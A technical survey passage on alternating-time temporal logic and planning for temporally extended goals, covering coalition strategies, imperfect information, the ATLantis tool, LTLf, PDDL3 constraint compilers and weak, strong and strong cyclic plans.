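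Suppose agent 3 wants to keep the cargo out of Paris. The claim that it can do so is written ⟨⟨3⟩⟩G ¬caP. The computation starts with states 1 to 8, where the cargo is not in Paris. It first removes states 7 and 8, because agents 1 and 2 can outvote agent 3 there and unload the cargo. It then removes state 6, because agent 1 can fly from there to state 7, and then state 2, because agent 1 can load the cargo there. The set {1, 3, 4, 5} remains, and agent 3 can keep the system in it by never fuelling the rocket.

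These are exactly the four states where ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩F caP is false, and the other states were removed in the same order as they were added for agents 1 and 2. Given the formula ¬⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩F caP, Jamroga's algorithm returns these four states without any actions, so it doesn't give agent 3's blocking plan. The algorithm produces a plan only if the formula's outermost operator names a coalition to carry it out.

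This restriction is needed because a negated claim can be true even when the outsiders have no blocking plan for the algorithm to return, as the earlier examples of simultaneous choice showed. Anyone who wants a blocking plan has to ask for it in a separate formula, such as ⟨⟨3⟩⟩G ¬caP.

The algorithm also returns only part of the plan for a nested formula. Given ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F (p ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F q), it uses the inner formula only to find the states from which A can enforce reaching q. The plan it returns leads to one of these states where p also holds, and ends there. To also get the route to q, a program must run the algorithm again on the inner formula.

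### The link to minimax search

Minimax is the classic method for choosing a move in games such as chess. A program assigns a payoff to each final position and works backwards, assuming that the opponent always chooses the move worst for the program. Jamroga points out that his algorithm can also do this. One labels the final positions with their payoffs, runs the algorithm once for each payoff v with the goal of reaching a position labelled v, and picks the highest payoff for which the algorithm returns a plan.

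The procedure gives the right answer if each label means "at least this payoff", but it can fail if each label means "exactly this payoff". Suppose a player can go left, after which the opponent chooses between payoffs of 3 and 5, or right, for a payoff of 1. Minimax chooses left, which guarantees at least 3. With exact labels, the player cannot guarantee a position labelled 3, since the opponent might choose 5, and cannot guarantee one labelled 5 either, so the procedure would choose right, which guarantees 1. Bulling and colleagues define the labels as "at least this payoff" when they describe best responses in a logic related to ATL.

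With that repair, the algorithm handles more kinds of games than minimax does. Minimax needs a finite tree of positions in which the players take turns, whereas Jamroga's algorithm also handles simultaneous moves and games that return to earlier positions. However, it considers only strategies that fix a definite action. In the two-player game where p becomes true if the moves match, neither player can guarantee anything about p, so the algorithm finds no plan for either one alone. Yet a player who chooses a move by tossing a coin will match the other's move half the time, whatever the other does.

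### Goals that need memory

The plans so far have one entry per state, so they are memoryless. Memoryless plans are enough for plain ATL but not for every ATL* goal, as the example of waiting one step before loading showed. Agents with memory can still achieve some of these goals by joining several memoryless plans.

Suppose agents 1 and 2 start in state 6, in London with a full tank and the cargo aboard. They want to unload the cargo in both London and Paris, in either order, which is the goal F caL ∧ F caP. Agent 3 might never refuel the rocket, so they can count on only one flight. They can unload the cargo (state 2), load it again (state 6), fly to Paris (state 7) and unload it there. This plan visits state 6 twice, and the agents must unload on the first visit and fly on the second, which no memoryless strategy allows.

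Bulling and colleagues give a law that splits such goals into parts. For agents with memory, being able to achieve F p ∧ F q is equivalent to being able to reach a state where one of the two is true and from which the coalition can still reach the other:

```
⟨⟨A⟩⟩(F p ∧ F q)  ↔  ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F ( (p ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F q) ∨ (q ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F p) )
```

The right-hand side is plain ATL, so Jamroga's algorithm can handle it. In the example, one run produces a plan for getting from state 6 to state 2, and another a plan for getting from state 2 to Paris. The two plans prescribe different actions in state 6, but agents can use both if they remember which one they are following. Memoryless agents cannot do this, so the law fails for them.

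Here the agents only have to remember whether they have already put the cargo down. Goranko, Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Semantics for ATL+ with Applications to Model Checking*, study the fragment ATL+, in which a coalition operator may apply to combinations of simple goals like this one. They show that strategies with very little memory are enough for this fragment. For full ATL*, Alur and colleagues replace the backward iteration with a construction based on tree automata, which takes far more computing time.

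### Agents who cannot tell states apart

Every plan above assumes that the agents know which state they are in. Suppose agents 1 and 2 work from a control room whose display does not show whether the cargo is in London or in the rocket. They cannot distinguish state 2 from state 6, so they cannot follow Jamroga's plan for them, which is to load in state 2 and fly in state 6.

To model this, logicians add a relation for each agent, written q ~a q′, which means that agent a cannot tell state q from state q′. They require a to have the same actions available in both. A memoryless strategy s for agent a is uniform if it prescribes the same action in such states:

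```
if q ~a q′, then s(q) = s(q′)
```

For strategies with memory, the same condition applies to histories. Two histories look alike to an agent if they have the same length and the agent cannot tell their states apart at any position. A joint strategy is uniform if each member's part is uniform for that member, because each member has to act on its own observations.

Under the usual requirement, stated in *Playing to Learn, or to Keep Secret* (2023), a coalition's uniform strategy must also enforce the goal from every state that at least one member considers possible, not just from the actual state. In the control room, agents 1 and 2 therefore need a strategy that delivers the cargo from both state 2 and state 6.

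No memoryless strategy guarantees that the cargo reaches Paris. If the agents load whenever they see this display, the cargo stays in the rocket in London, and if they fly, they may leave it behind. With memory, they can load, then fly, then unload. If the cargo was already aboard, the first step does no harm. So under imperfect information, memory matters even for a plain ATL formula such as ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩F caP.

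In an example from Bulling and colleagues, memory helps because the agent learns something. Frank, a prisoner, knows two passwords, one for each of two guards, but not which guard stands at which exit. If he gives a wrong password, he is caught. An accomplice, Charlie, has agreed not to raise the alarm and will tell Frank who the guards are if he asks. If Frank is not allowed to ask, even perfect memory does not help him. Once he has asked, he can distinguish his histories at the two exits, so a uniform strategy can prescribe a different password at each.

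### Knowing that a strategy works and knowing which

Suppose Frank is standing at one of the exits and has not yet asked. The uniform strategy "use the first password everywhere" works at one exit, and the uniform strategy "use the second password everywhere" works at the other. Frank knows that, whichever exit he is at, one of them would get him out, but he does not know which one.

*Dealing with imperfect information in Strategy Logic* (2019) separates three versions of ability that differ on this point:

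- A uniform strategy that achieves the goal exists.
- The agents know that such a strategy exists, but may not know which it is. Logicians call this ability *de dicto*.
- There is a particular strategy that the agents know achieves the goal. This is ability *de re*.

Frank's ability is *de dicto* but not *de re*. Only *de re* ability is of much use to a planner, because an agent cannot carry out a plan it cannot identify.

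With several agents, whether the right strategy can be identified also depends on whose knowledge is used. Bulling and colleagues describe a company that can wait or start production, either on its own or as a subcontractor. Its success depends on whether the market is in a bad period, in a good period for small firms, or dominated by a few large ones, and the company cannot tell these conditions apart. One adviser can recognise only the market dominated by large firms, and another can recognise only the bad period. In the good period for small firms, neither adviser can identify the right strategy alone, but they can together because each rules out one of the other two conditions.

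In the bad period, a memoryless company has no strategy even with the advisers' combined knowledge, because it would have to wait now and produce later, and the market looks the same to it at both times. It can still succeed if the advisers return after the first step and tell it what to do next. So the company can reach a state from which it can succeed, but it has no single strategy that succeeds from the start.

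With perfect information, a coalition can reach a goal exactly when the goal is already true or the coalition can force a next state from which it can reach the goal. The backward iteration for F applies this equivalence repeatedly. Bulling and colleagues show that the equivalence fails for memoryless agents with imperfect information, and name this as one of the main reasons why checking such agents is so difficult. The iteration chooses an action for each state separately, so it can violate uniformity, which requires an agent to choose the same action in all states it cannot tell apart, even if they are many steps apart.

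One remedy is to test whole strategies. A program picks a uniform strategy, deletes from the model every action the strategy rules out, and checks whether the goal is true on all the remaining paths. If not, it tries another. The number of candidates grows quickly. Even in the rocket example, agent 1 has nearly three million memoryless strategies if it can try to load and unload in every state. *Synthesis and Verification of Uniform Strategies* presents an algorithm that reduces the number of uniform strategies to search and returns one that works, if there is one. The algorithm gave promising results in tests on a simple family of models. For strategies with memory, no algorithm can determine in every case whether one that works exists.

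### Goals about knowledge

An agent's knowledge can also be the goal. Alice may want Bob to know the combination of a safe, or want him to know it without a third person finding out. *Tractable Multiagent Planning for Epistemic Goals* (van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2002) adds an operator K to ATL for such goals. K_a φ is true at a state if φ is true at every state that agent a cannot distinguish from it. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F K_a φ then means that coalition A can ensure that a eventually knows φ.

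The algorithm needs only one more case for the knowledge operator K_a. It computes the set of states where φ is true and keeps a state only if every state that agent a cannot tell apart from it is also in the set. The backward iteration then runs as before, with the remaining states, where K_a φ is true, as its target.

One test of the method used a model with two trains, a tunnel with room for only one of them, and a controller that operates the traffic lights. A train in the tunnel knows that the other train is not in it, while a train elsewhere does not know where the other is. To give a train this knowledge, the agents must therefore get it into the tunnel. All three agents can achieve this together, but no smaller group can guarantee it. The test used the model checker MOCHA, which reports whether a strategy exists but does not display it.

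MOCHA also lacks the operator K, so van der Hoek and Wooldridge translated their formulas into plain ATL. They list agent a's possible internal states. In their translation, a coalition can make a know φ if one of these states occurs only when φ is true and the coalition can force a into that state.

They treat this condition as both necessary and sufficient, but it is only sufficient. Suppose two internal states of a each guarantee φ, and the coalition can force a into one or the other while an outsider decides which. The coalition can then make sure that a comes to know φ, although it cannot force a into either particular state. A correct translation would require only that the coalition can force a into some state in the set of informative states. The two conditions are equivalent in the train example because being in the tunnel is the only informative state.

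More seriously, van der Hoek and Wooldridge do not require strategies to be uniform. One of their examples is meant to express that Bob can open a safe if he knows its combination. But their strategies may depend on the full state of the system, including the combination. As long as Bob is able to dial the number, he therefore has a strategy for opening the safe, which prescribes the right number in each state, and the condition about his knowledge makes no difference.

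Putting K in front of the claim does not help, because "Bob knows that he can open the safe" is also true. He has a successful strategy of this kind in every state he considers possible. Herzig and Troquard, in *Knowing How to Play*, trace the counterintuitive results of the original logic to such choices across states that the agent cannot distinguish. Bulling and colleagues describe a repair called Constructive Strategic Logic, which evaluates an ability claim at a set of states. The claim is true if one uniform strategy works from every state in the set, which gives ability *de re*.

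### ATLantis and the Goldseeker test

*Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (Léveillé, 2025) presents ATLantis, a tool that turns ATL goals into plans. BDI agents are programs built around beliefs, desires and intentions. Programmers usually write their plans by hand in a language such as AgentSpeak. Each plan lists actions and the conditions the agent's beliefs must meet before it may adopt the plan. ATLantis generates these plans in advance for every belief the agent might have, using an existing model checker, MCMAS, to find the strategies.

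Léveillé tested it on a game called Goldseeker. Two agents start at random positions on a four-row, three-column grid with some obstacles. Both must mine the treasure while standing on its square, and each may mine only once. An agent can see along its own row and column but does not know at first where it is. The ATL goal is for both agents to reach the treasure before either has mined, in a state where they can take it in the next step.

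ATLantis produced 11,025 plans for one agent, and the run for the game took just under five minutes. 11,025 is the number of different beliefs the tool can represent. It stores a set of possible values for each agent's row and column, with 15 nonempty sets for a row and 7 for a column, which gives 15 × 7 × 15 × 7 = 11,025 combinations. It cannot exactly represent a belief that links two coordinates, such as "we are in different rows".

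Léveillé departs from the standard definition by calling a strategy uniform if it is the only one that achieves the goal. In an example where the agent can see everything, he classes several strategies as non-uniform because there are many of them. By the standard definition they are all uniform, since any strategy is uniform when the agent can tell all states apart.

The difference affects which formulas count as true. In another of Léveillé's examples, an agent cannot tell two states apart, and to make p false in the next state it has to choose action b in one and action a in the other. Léveillé counts the claim that the agent can make p false as true. Under the standard semantics for imperfect information, the claim is false because neither action works in both states. Like Frank, the agent knows that one of the two actions would work but not which one.

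For Goldseeker, Léveillé set ATLantis to skip the search for uniform strategies, reasoning that agents who can move freely will usually have many ways to win. If MCMAS uses "uniform" in its standard sense, that search would have ensured that an uncertain agent could follow its plan. MCMAS also lets only one agent be uncertain, and ATLantis inherits this restriction, so it computes each agent's plans as if the agent's partner knew everything.

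The agents got the treasure in the game Léveillé describes, but they chose a new plan after each observation and carried out only its first action. This gave them repeated chances to correct a wrong move. It also means that correct plans did not guarantee their success. Even if each plan leads to the treasure when followed to the end, an agent that keeps switching plans could take one useless first step after another. At one point an agent walked into the edge of the grid and stayed where it was. Léveillé attributes this to the absence of uniform strategies, but a simpler explanation is that F sets no deadline, so a plan that wastes a step still satisfies the formula. He has not yet tried the tool on a larger system.

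Léveillé also writes that the use of ATL in multi-agent planning appears to be unexplored, both for BDI agents and in planning theory generally. The general claim is mistaken, since van der Hoek and Wooldridge presented multi-agent planning as a model-checking problem for an extension of ATL in 2002, and Jamroga's algorithm returned joint plans in 2004. *Synthesis and Verification of Uniform Strategies* goes further by searching specifically for strategies that agents with limited information can carry out. None of these works generates AgentSpeak plans, so the claim about BDI agents may be right.

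## Planning for goals about a whole course of events

Most AI planning research starts from a simpler situation than ATL does. A single planner chooses every action, and each action has exactly one possible result in each state. The rocket example becomes such a problem if one planner directs all three agents. No agent is then outside the coalition, so a plan for a goal φ exists exactly when ⟨⟨1,2,3⟩⟩φ is true, that is, when some path from the initial state satisfies φ. Because a plan in this setting is a list of actions, it can prescribe different actions on two visits to the same state.

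In classical planning, the goal is a set of acceptable final states. STRIPS, a planning formalism from 1971, describes each action by its preconditions and the facts it makes true or false. The planner looks for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal state. In the late 1990s Fahiem Bacchus and Froduald Kabanza, among others, began to use temporal formulas as goals, so that a goal could be a condition on the whole execution. *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic* (2022) describes their work and early work on planning by model checking as pioneering.

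A small example shows why the final state may not be enough. Yao, Alechina and Logan, in *Intention Progression with Temporally Extended Goals*, describe a Mars rover that has to get to a certain location without falling into a hole. Suppose it starts in cell A of this map, there is a hole at H, and its target is T:

```
A   H   T
B   C   D
```

The rover can wait or move to a neighbouring cell, but not diagonally, and it can climb out of the hole. The plans A, H, T and A, B, C, D, T end in the same state. A planner that checks only final states accepts both, and prefers the first if it also minimizes the number of moves. The temporal goal ¬hole U at_T rules out the first plan.

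### The main kinds of goal

Pistore and Vardi (2007), in *The Planning Spectrum*, distinguish goals of reaching a condition, goals of maintaining one, and combinations of the two. In the rocket example, the most common kinds look like this:

| Kind | LTL formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| reach | F caP | the cargo is in Paris at some point |
| maintain | G roL | the rocket never leaves London |
| reach, then maintain | F G caP | from some point on, the cargo stays in Paris |
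| reach while avoiding | ¬roP U caR | the cargo goes aboard, and the rocket is not in Paris before that |
| order | F (caP ∧ F roL) | the cargo gets to Paris, and the rocket is in London then or later |
| respond | G (caR → F caP) | whenever the cargo is aboard, it later gets to Paris |
| repeat | G F caP | the cargo is in Paris infinitely often |

The formula for order, F (p ∧ F q), requires q to be true at or after some point where p is true, but q may also have been true earlier. Adding the condition ¬q U p rules that out.

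### When the sequence ends

LTL formulas are evaluated on infinite paths, but most plans end. LTLf keeps LTL's syntax but evaluates formulas on finite sequences of states. F φ means that φ is true at some point up to and including the last state, and G φ means that φ is true at every such point. X φ is true only if there is a next state where φ is true, so even "X true" is false in the last state.

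In *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013), De Giacomo and Vardi pointed out that planning researchers had paid little attention to how the meaning of familiar formulas changes on finite sequences. For example, G F p means on an infinite path that p is true infinitely often, but on a finite sequence it means only that p is true in the last state. This is because G F p requires F p to be true at every point, including the last, where F p is true only if p is. If p is true in the last state, F p is also true at every earlier point. F G p means the same on a finite sequence, so the two formulas no longer distinguish repeating a condition from making it permanent.

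Suppose the planner wants the rocket to carry the cargo back and forth for ever, which is the goal G F caP ∧ G F caL. This infinite path satisfies it:

1, 6, 7, 11, 8, 5, 2, 6, 7, 11, 8, 5, 2, …

The cargo is in Paris in state 11 and back in London in state 2. No finite sequence satisfies the same formula, however many trips the rocket makes, because the cargo would have to be in both cities in the last state. Yet the single delivery 1, 6, 7, 11 satisfies G F caP. The respond formula G (caR → F caP) still means, on a finite sequence, that the cargo gets to Paris whenever it has been aboard.

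Some planners use another convention, in which the last state repeats forever. G F p again means that p is true at the end, but X p is true in the last state if p is.

LTLf can describe a whole planning problem. De Giacomo and Vardi write the initial state, the effects of the actions and the goal as one formula, which some finite sequence satisfies exactly when a plan exists. They note that LTLf, like LTL, can require an action's precondition to be true whenever the action occurs, but cannot express that the action is possible whenever its precondition is true, because a formula describes only what happens. LTLf also cannot express that a sequence has an even number of states. Their extension LDLf can, because it adds regular expressions, and checking whether a formula is satisfiable has the same worst-case complexity in both logics.

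### Rewriting the goal after each action

Bacchus and Kabanza's method, called progression, rewrites the goal as the plan grows. Given a formula φ and the current state s, it computes what the rest of the sequence has to satisfy for φ to be true from s onwards:

```
prog(p, s)      =  true if p is true at s, otherwise false
prog(¬φ, s)     =  ¬prog(φ, s)
prog(φ ∧ ψ, s)  =  prog(φ, s) ∧ prog(ψ, s)
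prog(X φ, s)    =  φ
prog(φ U ψ, s)  =  prog(ψ, s) ∨ (prog(φ, s) ∧ (φ U ψ))
```

The last rule reflects that φ U ψ is true exactly when either ψ is true now, or φ is true now and φ U ψ is true in the next state.

For the rover, the goal is ¬hole U at_T. In cell A, at_T is false and ¬hole is true, so the rule gives false ∨ (true ∧ (¬hole U at_T)), which simplifies to the original goal. If the rover then moves to H, at_T and ¬hole are both false, so the result is false and the planner can discard every plan that begins this way. If it instead goes through B, C and D, the goal stays the same at each step. At T the result is true, so the rover has achieved the goal whatever it does afterwards.

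Some goals never become true through progression. Progressing G ¬hole through a cell without a hole always gives G ¬hole again. When a finite plan ends, the planner therefore has to evaluate the remaining formula in the last state by the rules of LTLf, under which G ¬hole is true if the rover is not in a hole.

Progression prunes plans that have already broken a condition well, but it gives little guidance on how to reach a target. The rover's goal is the same formula at B and at D, although D is next to the target. On a large map, a planner that relies on progression alone would search in all directions. The formulas can also grow. If p is true and q is false in the current state, F (p ∧ F q) becomes F q ∨ F (p ∧ F q). This is equivalent to F q, but a program that doesn't recognise the equivalence will keep the longer formula.

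### Running an automaton alongside the domain

De Giacomo and Vardi (2000), in *Automata-Theoretic Approach to Planning for Temporally Extended Goals*, translate the goal into an automaton before planning starts. An automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads a sequence one element at a time. They use Büchi automata, which read infinite sequences and accept one if some run on it visits an accepting state infinitely often. For ¬hole U at_T, three states are enough:

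```
u0 (under way)  --not at T, no hole-->  u0
u0              --at T-------------->  u1
u0              --hole, not at T---->  u2
u1 (reached)    --anything---------->  u1    accepting
u2 (failed)     --anything---------->  u2
```

Yao and colleagues draw almost the same machine, with a reward for entering u1 and an infinite penalty for entering u2. Their condition for entering u2 is just "hole", so it is unclear what happens if the target itself is a hole. The formula ¬hole U at_T allows a hole at the target, because it requires only that the rover avoid holes before it reaches T. The goal ¬hole U (at_T ∧ ¬hole) excludes a hole at the target as well.

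The planner now searches through pairs consisting of an automaton state and a cell. At each step, the automaton reads the current cell while the rover's action determines the next one. The safe plan runs as follows:

| Pair | Action | Automaton reads | Next pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| (u0, A) | down | A | (u0, B) |
| (u0, B) | right | B | (u0, C) |
| (u0, C) | right | C | (u0, D) |
| (u0, D) | up | D | (u0, T) |
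| (u0, T) | wait | T | (u1, T) |
| (u1, T) | wait | T | (u1, T) |

The short plan leads from (u0, A) to (u0, H) and then to (u2, T), where the automaton can never accept. Both plans take the rover to T, but the automaton state records how it got there.

A plan exists exactly when the planner can reach an accepting pair from which it can return to the same pair. The algorithm therefore returns a finite list of actions followed by a loop, which here consists only of waiting. For the rocket's goal of carrying the cargo back and forth, the loop is the round trip. If the plan may end, it needs no loop, and the temporal goal becomes an ordinary goal of reaching a pair that contains u1.

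For the rover's goal, the two methods track the same information, because the three formulas that progression produces (the goal itself, true and false) correspond to the automaton's states u0, u1 and u2. Progression generates the formulas as needed during the search, whereas the automaton is built before the search starts, so a program can add it to the domain description and give the result to an ordinary planner.

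Some automata have to be nondeterministic. The one for F G q starts in a state where it can read any input, and at some point where q is true it moves to an accepting state, where it can stay only while q remains true. The move must come at a moment after which q is never false, but the automaton has read only the input up to that moment. This causes no problem when actions have certain results, because the planner can search for the actions and the right moment together. When an action can have several results, the right moment may depend on events that have not happened yet.

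De Giacomo and Vardi show that planning for these goals is PSPACE-complete when the domain is described compactly, which is the same worst-case complexity as STRIPS planning. This result applies when the automaton is already given. Translating an LTL formula into an automaton can produce one exponentially larger than the formula.

De Giacomo and Vardi also consider planners that do not know the initial state. The construction runs one copy of the domain and the automaton for each possible initial state. If the plan is a fixed list of actions, all copies must take the same actions. If the plan can depend on observations, two copies must take the same action as long as the planner has observed the same things in both. This is the uniformity condition on strategies in another form. Planning with a fixed list then becomes EXPSPACE-complete, and they attribute the increase in complexity to the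 uncertainty about the initial state, not to the temporal goals.

### Constraints and preferences in PDDL3

Planning programs usually take their problems in PDDL, a standard description language. Gerevini and Long (2005), in *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3*, extended it with conditions on the whole sequence of states, for use in the fifth International Planning Competition. They did not allow arbitrary nesting of temporal operators, and instead provided a list of ready-made constraints, including these:

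| Constraint | Condition on the sequence |
|---|---|
| (always φ) | φ is true in every state |
| (sometime φ) | φ is true in some state |
| (within t φ) | φ is true in some state no later than time t |
| (at-most-once φ) | φ is true during at most one unbroken stretch |
| (sometime-before φ ψ) | if φ is true in a state, ψ was true in an earlier one |
| (sometime-after φ ψ) | if φ is true in a state, ψ is true then or later |

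The list has no "until", but the rover's goal can be written without it. Together, (sometime at_T) and (sometime-before hole at_T) require the rover to reach T before it enters any hole. The visit to T must come strictly earlier, so the combination also excludes a hole at the target and is equivalent to ¬hole U (at_T ∧ ¬hole).

Gerevini and Long give LTL equivalents for several constraints, but the one for (at-most-once φ), G (φ → (φ U G ¬φ)), can fail because plans are finite. If φ is caP, the plan 1, 6, 7, 11 meets the constraint as they define it, because the cargo is in Paris during only one stretch. The plan violates the LTL formula, which requires the cargo, once in Paris, to leave for good, because it ends with the cargo still there. Replacing U with the weaker operator that lets φ remain true to the end repairs the equivalence.

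PDDL3 constraints are about states. *Planning with Qualitative Action-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL* introduces similar constraints on the actions in a plan.

PDDL3 also has preferences, which are goals or constraints that a plan may violate for a penalty. The user names a preference, and the expression "is-violated" followed by that name counts its violations in the formula for the plan's total cost. Suppose the rover must end at T, with a preference for avoiding the hole on the way, and a plan's cost is the number of moves plus a penalty w for violating the preference. The route through the hole costs 2 + w and the safe route costs 4. A planner that minimises cost will send the rover through the hole if w is 1, but not if w is 3.

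A preference is either satisfied or violated, so a plan's total penalty can depend on how the user groups conditions. In an example of Gerevini and Long's, several tourists would like to see Paris. If the preference is that all tourists visit Paris, a plan incurs at most one penalty, even if none of them gets there. If there is a separate preference for each tourist, the plan incurs a penalty for every tourist who misses the city.

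### Compiling constraints away

Many systems now turn a problem with temporal constraints into one without them, so that they can use existing planners. *On Planning with Qualitative State-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL3 by Compiling them Away* (Bonassi, Gerevini and colleagues, 2021) introduced TCORE, a compiler that does this. TCORE adds facts to the state that record what has happened so far, much as the automaton's state does. For (sometime-before hole at_T), it adds a fact "seen" that becomes true when the rover reaches T. It allows actions that would put the rover in a hole only if "seen" is already true, so the move from A to H is no longer available.

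TCORE first has to list every action with every combination of objects it could apply to. In a problem with many objects, this list can be far longer than the original description. *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues, 2025) presents two compilers that avoid this step. LiftedTCORE still predicts an action's effects, but works from the general action descriptions. LCC doesn't predict effects, so it lets the rover move into the hole and then blocks every further action. Because LCC detects a violation one step late, it adds a final action that checks the last state.

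Mantenoglou and colleagues tested the compilers on 280 problems based on the seven domains of the latest planning competition. They passed each compiled problem to the same planner, LAMA, with a limit of 30 minutes. They also included LTL-C, an older compiler that translates constraints into automata but cannot handle a type of action effect that occurs in two of the domains. Adding up their results for the other five domains gives a fairer comparison with it:

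| Compiler | Solved, all 280 problems | Solved, 200 problems that LTL-C supports |
|---|---|---|
| LCC | 246 | 173 |
| TCORE | 245 | 173 |
| LiftedTCORE | 238 | 165 |
| LTL-C | 158 | 158 |

Most of LTL-C's deficit therefore comes from the domains it does not support.

The new compilers barely change the number of problems solved, but their output is much smaller. Compiled problems averaged 7 actions with LiftedTCORE and 8 with LCC, compared with about 21,000 with TCORE. LCC compiled a problem in 0.003 seconds on average, while TCORE took about five seconds. LAMA gains little from the shorter descriptions because it lists all the combinations itself before it starts searching. Mantenoglou and colleagues expect larger benefits once planners that skip this step can handle complex preconditions and effects. On an older set of problems with hundreds of constraints, TCORE remained the best of the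 three.

LCC's delay of one step can make the search much larger. In one domain, with constraints about all or some objects, LAMA examined an average of 408,000 search nodes after compilation with LCC and 224 with LiftedTCORE. But LCC's formulas are simpler, and in another domain LAMA examined only about a fifth as many nodes with LCC as with LiftedTCORE.

The pure-past approach limits what the planner must track by expressing goals in a different language, whose formulas describe what has happened by the end of the plan. The rover's goal becomes "at some point the rover was at T and had not been in a hole before then". After each action, the planner only has to update the truth values of a few parts of this formula. The translation into an ordinary planning problem is polynomial, whereas an automaton can be exponentially larger than its formula.

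### Robots, users and endless tasks

A robot arm has infinitely many possible grasps and movements, so some planners first draft a plan, then sample concrete grasps and movements for it, and revise the draft if none work. *When Automata Meet Streams* (2026) argues that existing compilations do not fit this procedure. Several need a complete list of objects in advance, others insert bookkeeping actions between the robot's real ones, and LiftedTCORE compares objects in a way that conflicts with the sampling. The paper mainly aims to provide a compilation without these features.

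Other work helps people choose goals. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) presents a system that translates users' temporal goals from ordinary language into LTLf and explains which of them conflict. In its example, someone wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match. Dinner and the match are both in the evening, so those two goals form the smallest set that no plan can satisfy. If the person gives up either one, a plan can satisfy the remaining goals.

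LTLf+ extends LTLf to tasks that never end by applying LTLf formulas to the finite beginnings of an infinite path. A goal can require that every beginning satisfies a formula, that some beginning does, that infinitely many do, or that all but finitely many do. This restores the distinction between G F caP and F G caP, which LTLf loses. The first means that infinitely many beginnings end with the cargo in Paris, and the second means that all but finitely many do.

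*Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (2025) explains the computational advantage. Each LTLf part has a deterministic automaton, one with a single next state for each state and input. Running these automata in parallel avoids the difficult step of making a Büchi automaton deterministic, which program synthesis from LTL usually requires because the environment can react to what the program does. *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* (2026) concerns a smaller class of goals that excludes G F caP. Goals in this class combine requirements on every beginning of a course of events with requirements on some beginning.

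## Planning under uncertain outcomes, and where it parts from coalition formulas

So far, every action in a planning problem has had exactly one result in each state. A plan then produces a single course of events, and a temporal goal is either true or false of it. Real actions are less reliable. If a block can slip out of a robot's gripper, the same plan can produce many courses of events, and the goal F held may be true of some and false of others. To determine whether the plan succeeds, we must therefore also specify which of its executions have to satisfy the formula.

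### Weak, strong and strong cyclic plans

Suppose a robot has to pick up a block from a table:

```
table --wait--> table
table --grip--> held, or table if the block slips
held  --keep--> held
```

A plan is a rule that fixes the robot's next action for every history, which makes it the same thing as a history-based strategy. Its possible executions form a tree that branches wherever an action can have more than one result. Planning researchers distinguish three kinds of plan for reaching a goal:

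- A plan is weak if at least one execution reaches the goal.
- A plan is strong if every execution reaches the goal.
- A plan is strong cyclic if every partial execution that has not yet reached the goal can still do so while the robot keeps following the plan.

| Plan | Weak | Strong cyclic | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| wait for ever | no | no | no |
| grip once, then wait for ever | yes | no | no |
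| grip until the block holds | yes | yes | no |

The second plan is not strong cyclic because the robot stops after one slip. The third is not strong because the block might slip every time. No plan for this gripper is strong, so a planner that requires a strong plan returns nothing, while a planner that accepts any weak plan may return the second. Pistore and Vardi consider strong cyclic plans a workable compromise, since they fail only if the action keeps failing forever.

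The definition does not involve probabilities. If each grip holds with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the third plan succeeds with probability 1, and the chance of ten slips in a row is one in ten billion. But if the block is too heavy for the gripper, every attempt fails and the plan keeps retrying forever. A planner cannot detect this if its model lists "held" as a possible result of every grip.

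### A hostile and a friendly player

The definition of a strong cyclic plan covers only goals of reaching a state. To extend it to all LTL goals, Pistore and Vardi describe a game. The plan fixes the robot's actions before the game begins, and two players then choose the outcomes of those actions. The hostile player, A, tries to make the goal false, and the friendly player, E, tries to make it true.

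A goal in this language has the form α. φ, where φ is an LTL formula and α is a word such as AE that gives the order of turns. During a turn, a player chooses outcomes for any finite number of steps, possibly none. If the word is finite, the last player chooses all the remaining outcomes. For a finite execution p of the plan:

```
p ⊨ Aα. φ   iff  every finite continuation of p satisfies α. φ
p ⊨ Eα. φ   iff  some finite continuation of p satisfies α. φ
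p ⊨ A. φ    iff  φ is true of every infinite continuation of p
p ⊨ E. φ    iff  φ is true of some infinite continuation of p
```

A plan satisfies the goal if this holds at the start, before any outcome has occurred. So `A. F held` requires a strong plan, and `E. F held` requires a weak one. `AE. F held` requires a strong cyclic plan, because the friendly player must be able to complete the execution successfully wherever the hostile player stops.

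These games predate their use in planning. In an abstract collected by Kautz, Thomas and Vardi, Erich Grädel calls them path games because each move follows a whole path through a graph instead of a single edge. He traces them to the Banach–Mazur games of descriptive set theory.

The word α can be arbitrarily long, but most words are redundant. Two consecutive turns by the same player amount to one. AEAE is also equivalent to AE. If the friendly player can win despite a second hostile turn, he can win without it. Conversely, if he can win under AE, he can win under AEAE by passing on his first turn, which merges the two hostile turns into one. This leaves six finite words. Games in which the players alternate forever add two more, one for each starting player.

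Pistore and Vardi prove that the eight remaining orders all differ by means of a tree with two possible outcomes at every step. One can think of a coin that someone tosses for ever, with the players deciding how it lands:

| Turns | Who chooses the outcomes | Goals the friendly player can secure |
|---|---|---|
| A | hostile player throughout | none of those below |
| AEA | hostile, then friendly, then hostile for good | F heads |
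| AEAE… | alternating for ever, hostile first | F heads, G F heads |
| AE | hostile, then friendly for good | F heads, G F heads, F G heads |
| EA | friendly, then hostile for good | F heads, X heads |
| EAEA… | alternating for ever, friendly first | F heads, X heads, G F heads |
| EAE | friendly, then hostile, then friendly for good | F heads, X heads, G F heads, F G heads |
| E | friendly player throughout | all of these, and G ¬tails |

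In the following diagram, an arrow means that a plan that satisfies a goal under the first order also satisfies it under the second, whatever the LTL formula:

```
A  →  AEA  →  AEAE…  →  AE
       ↓        ↓        ↓
      EA   →  EAEA…  →  EAE  →  E
```

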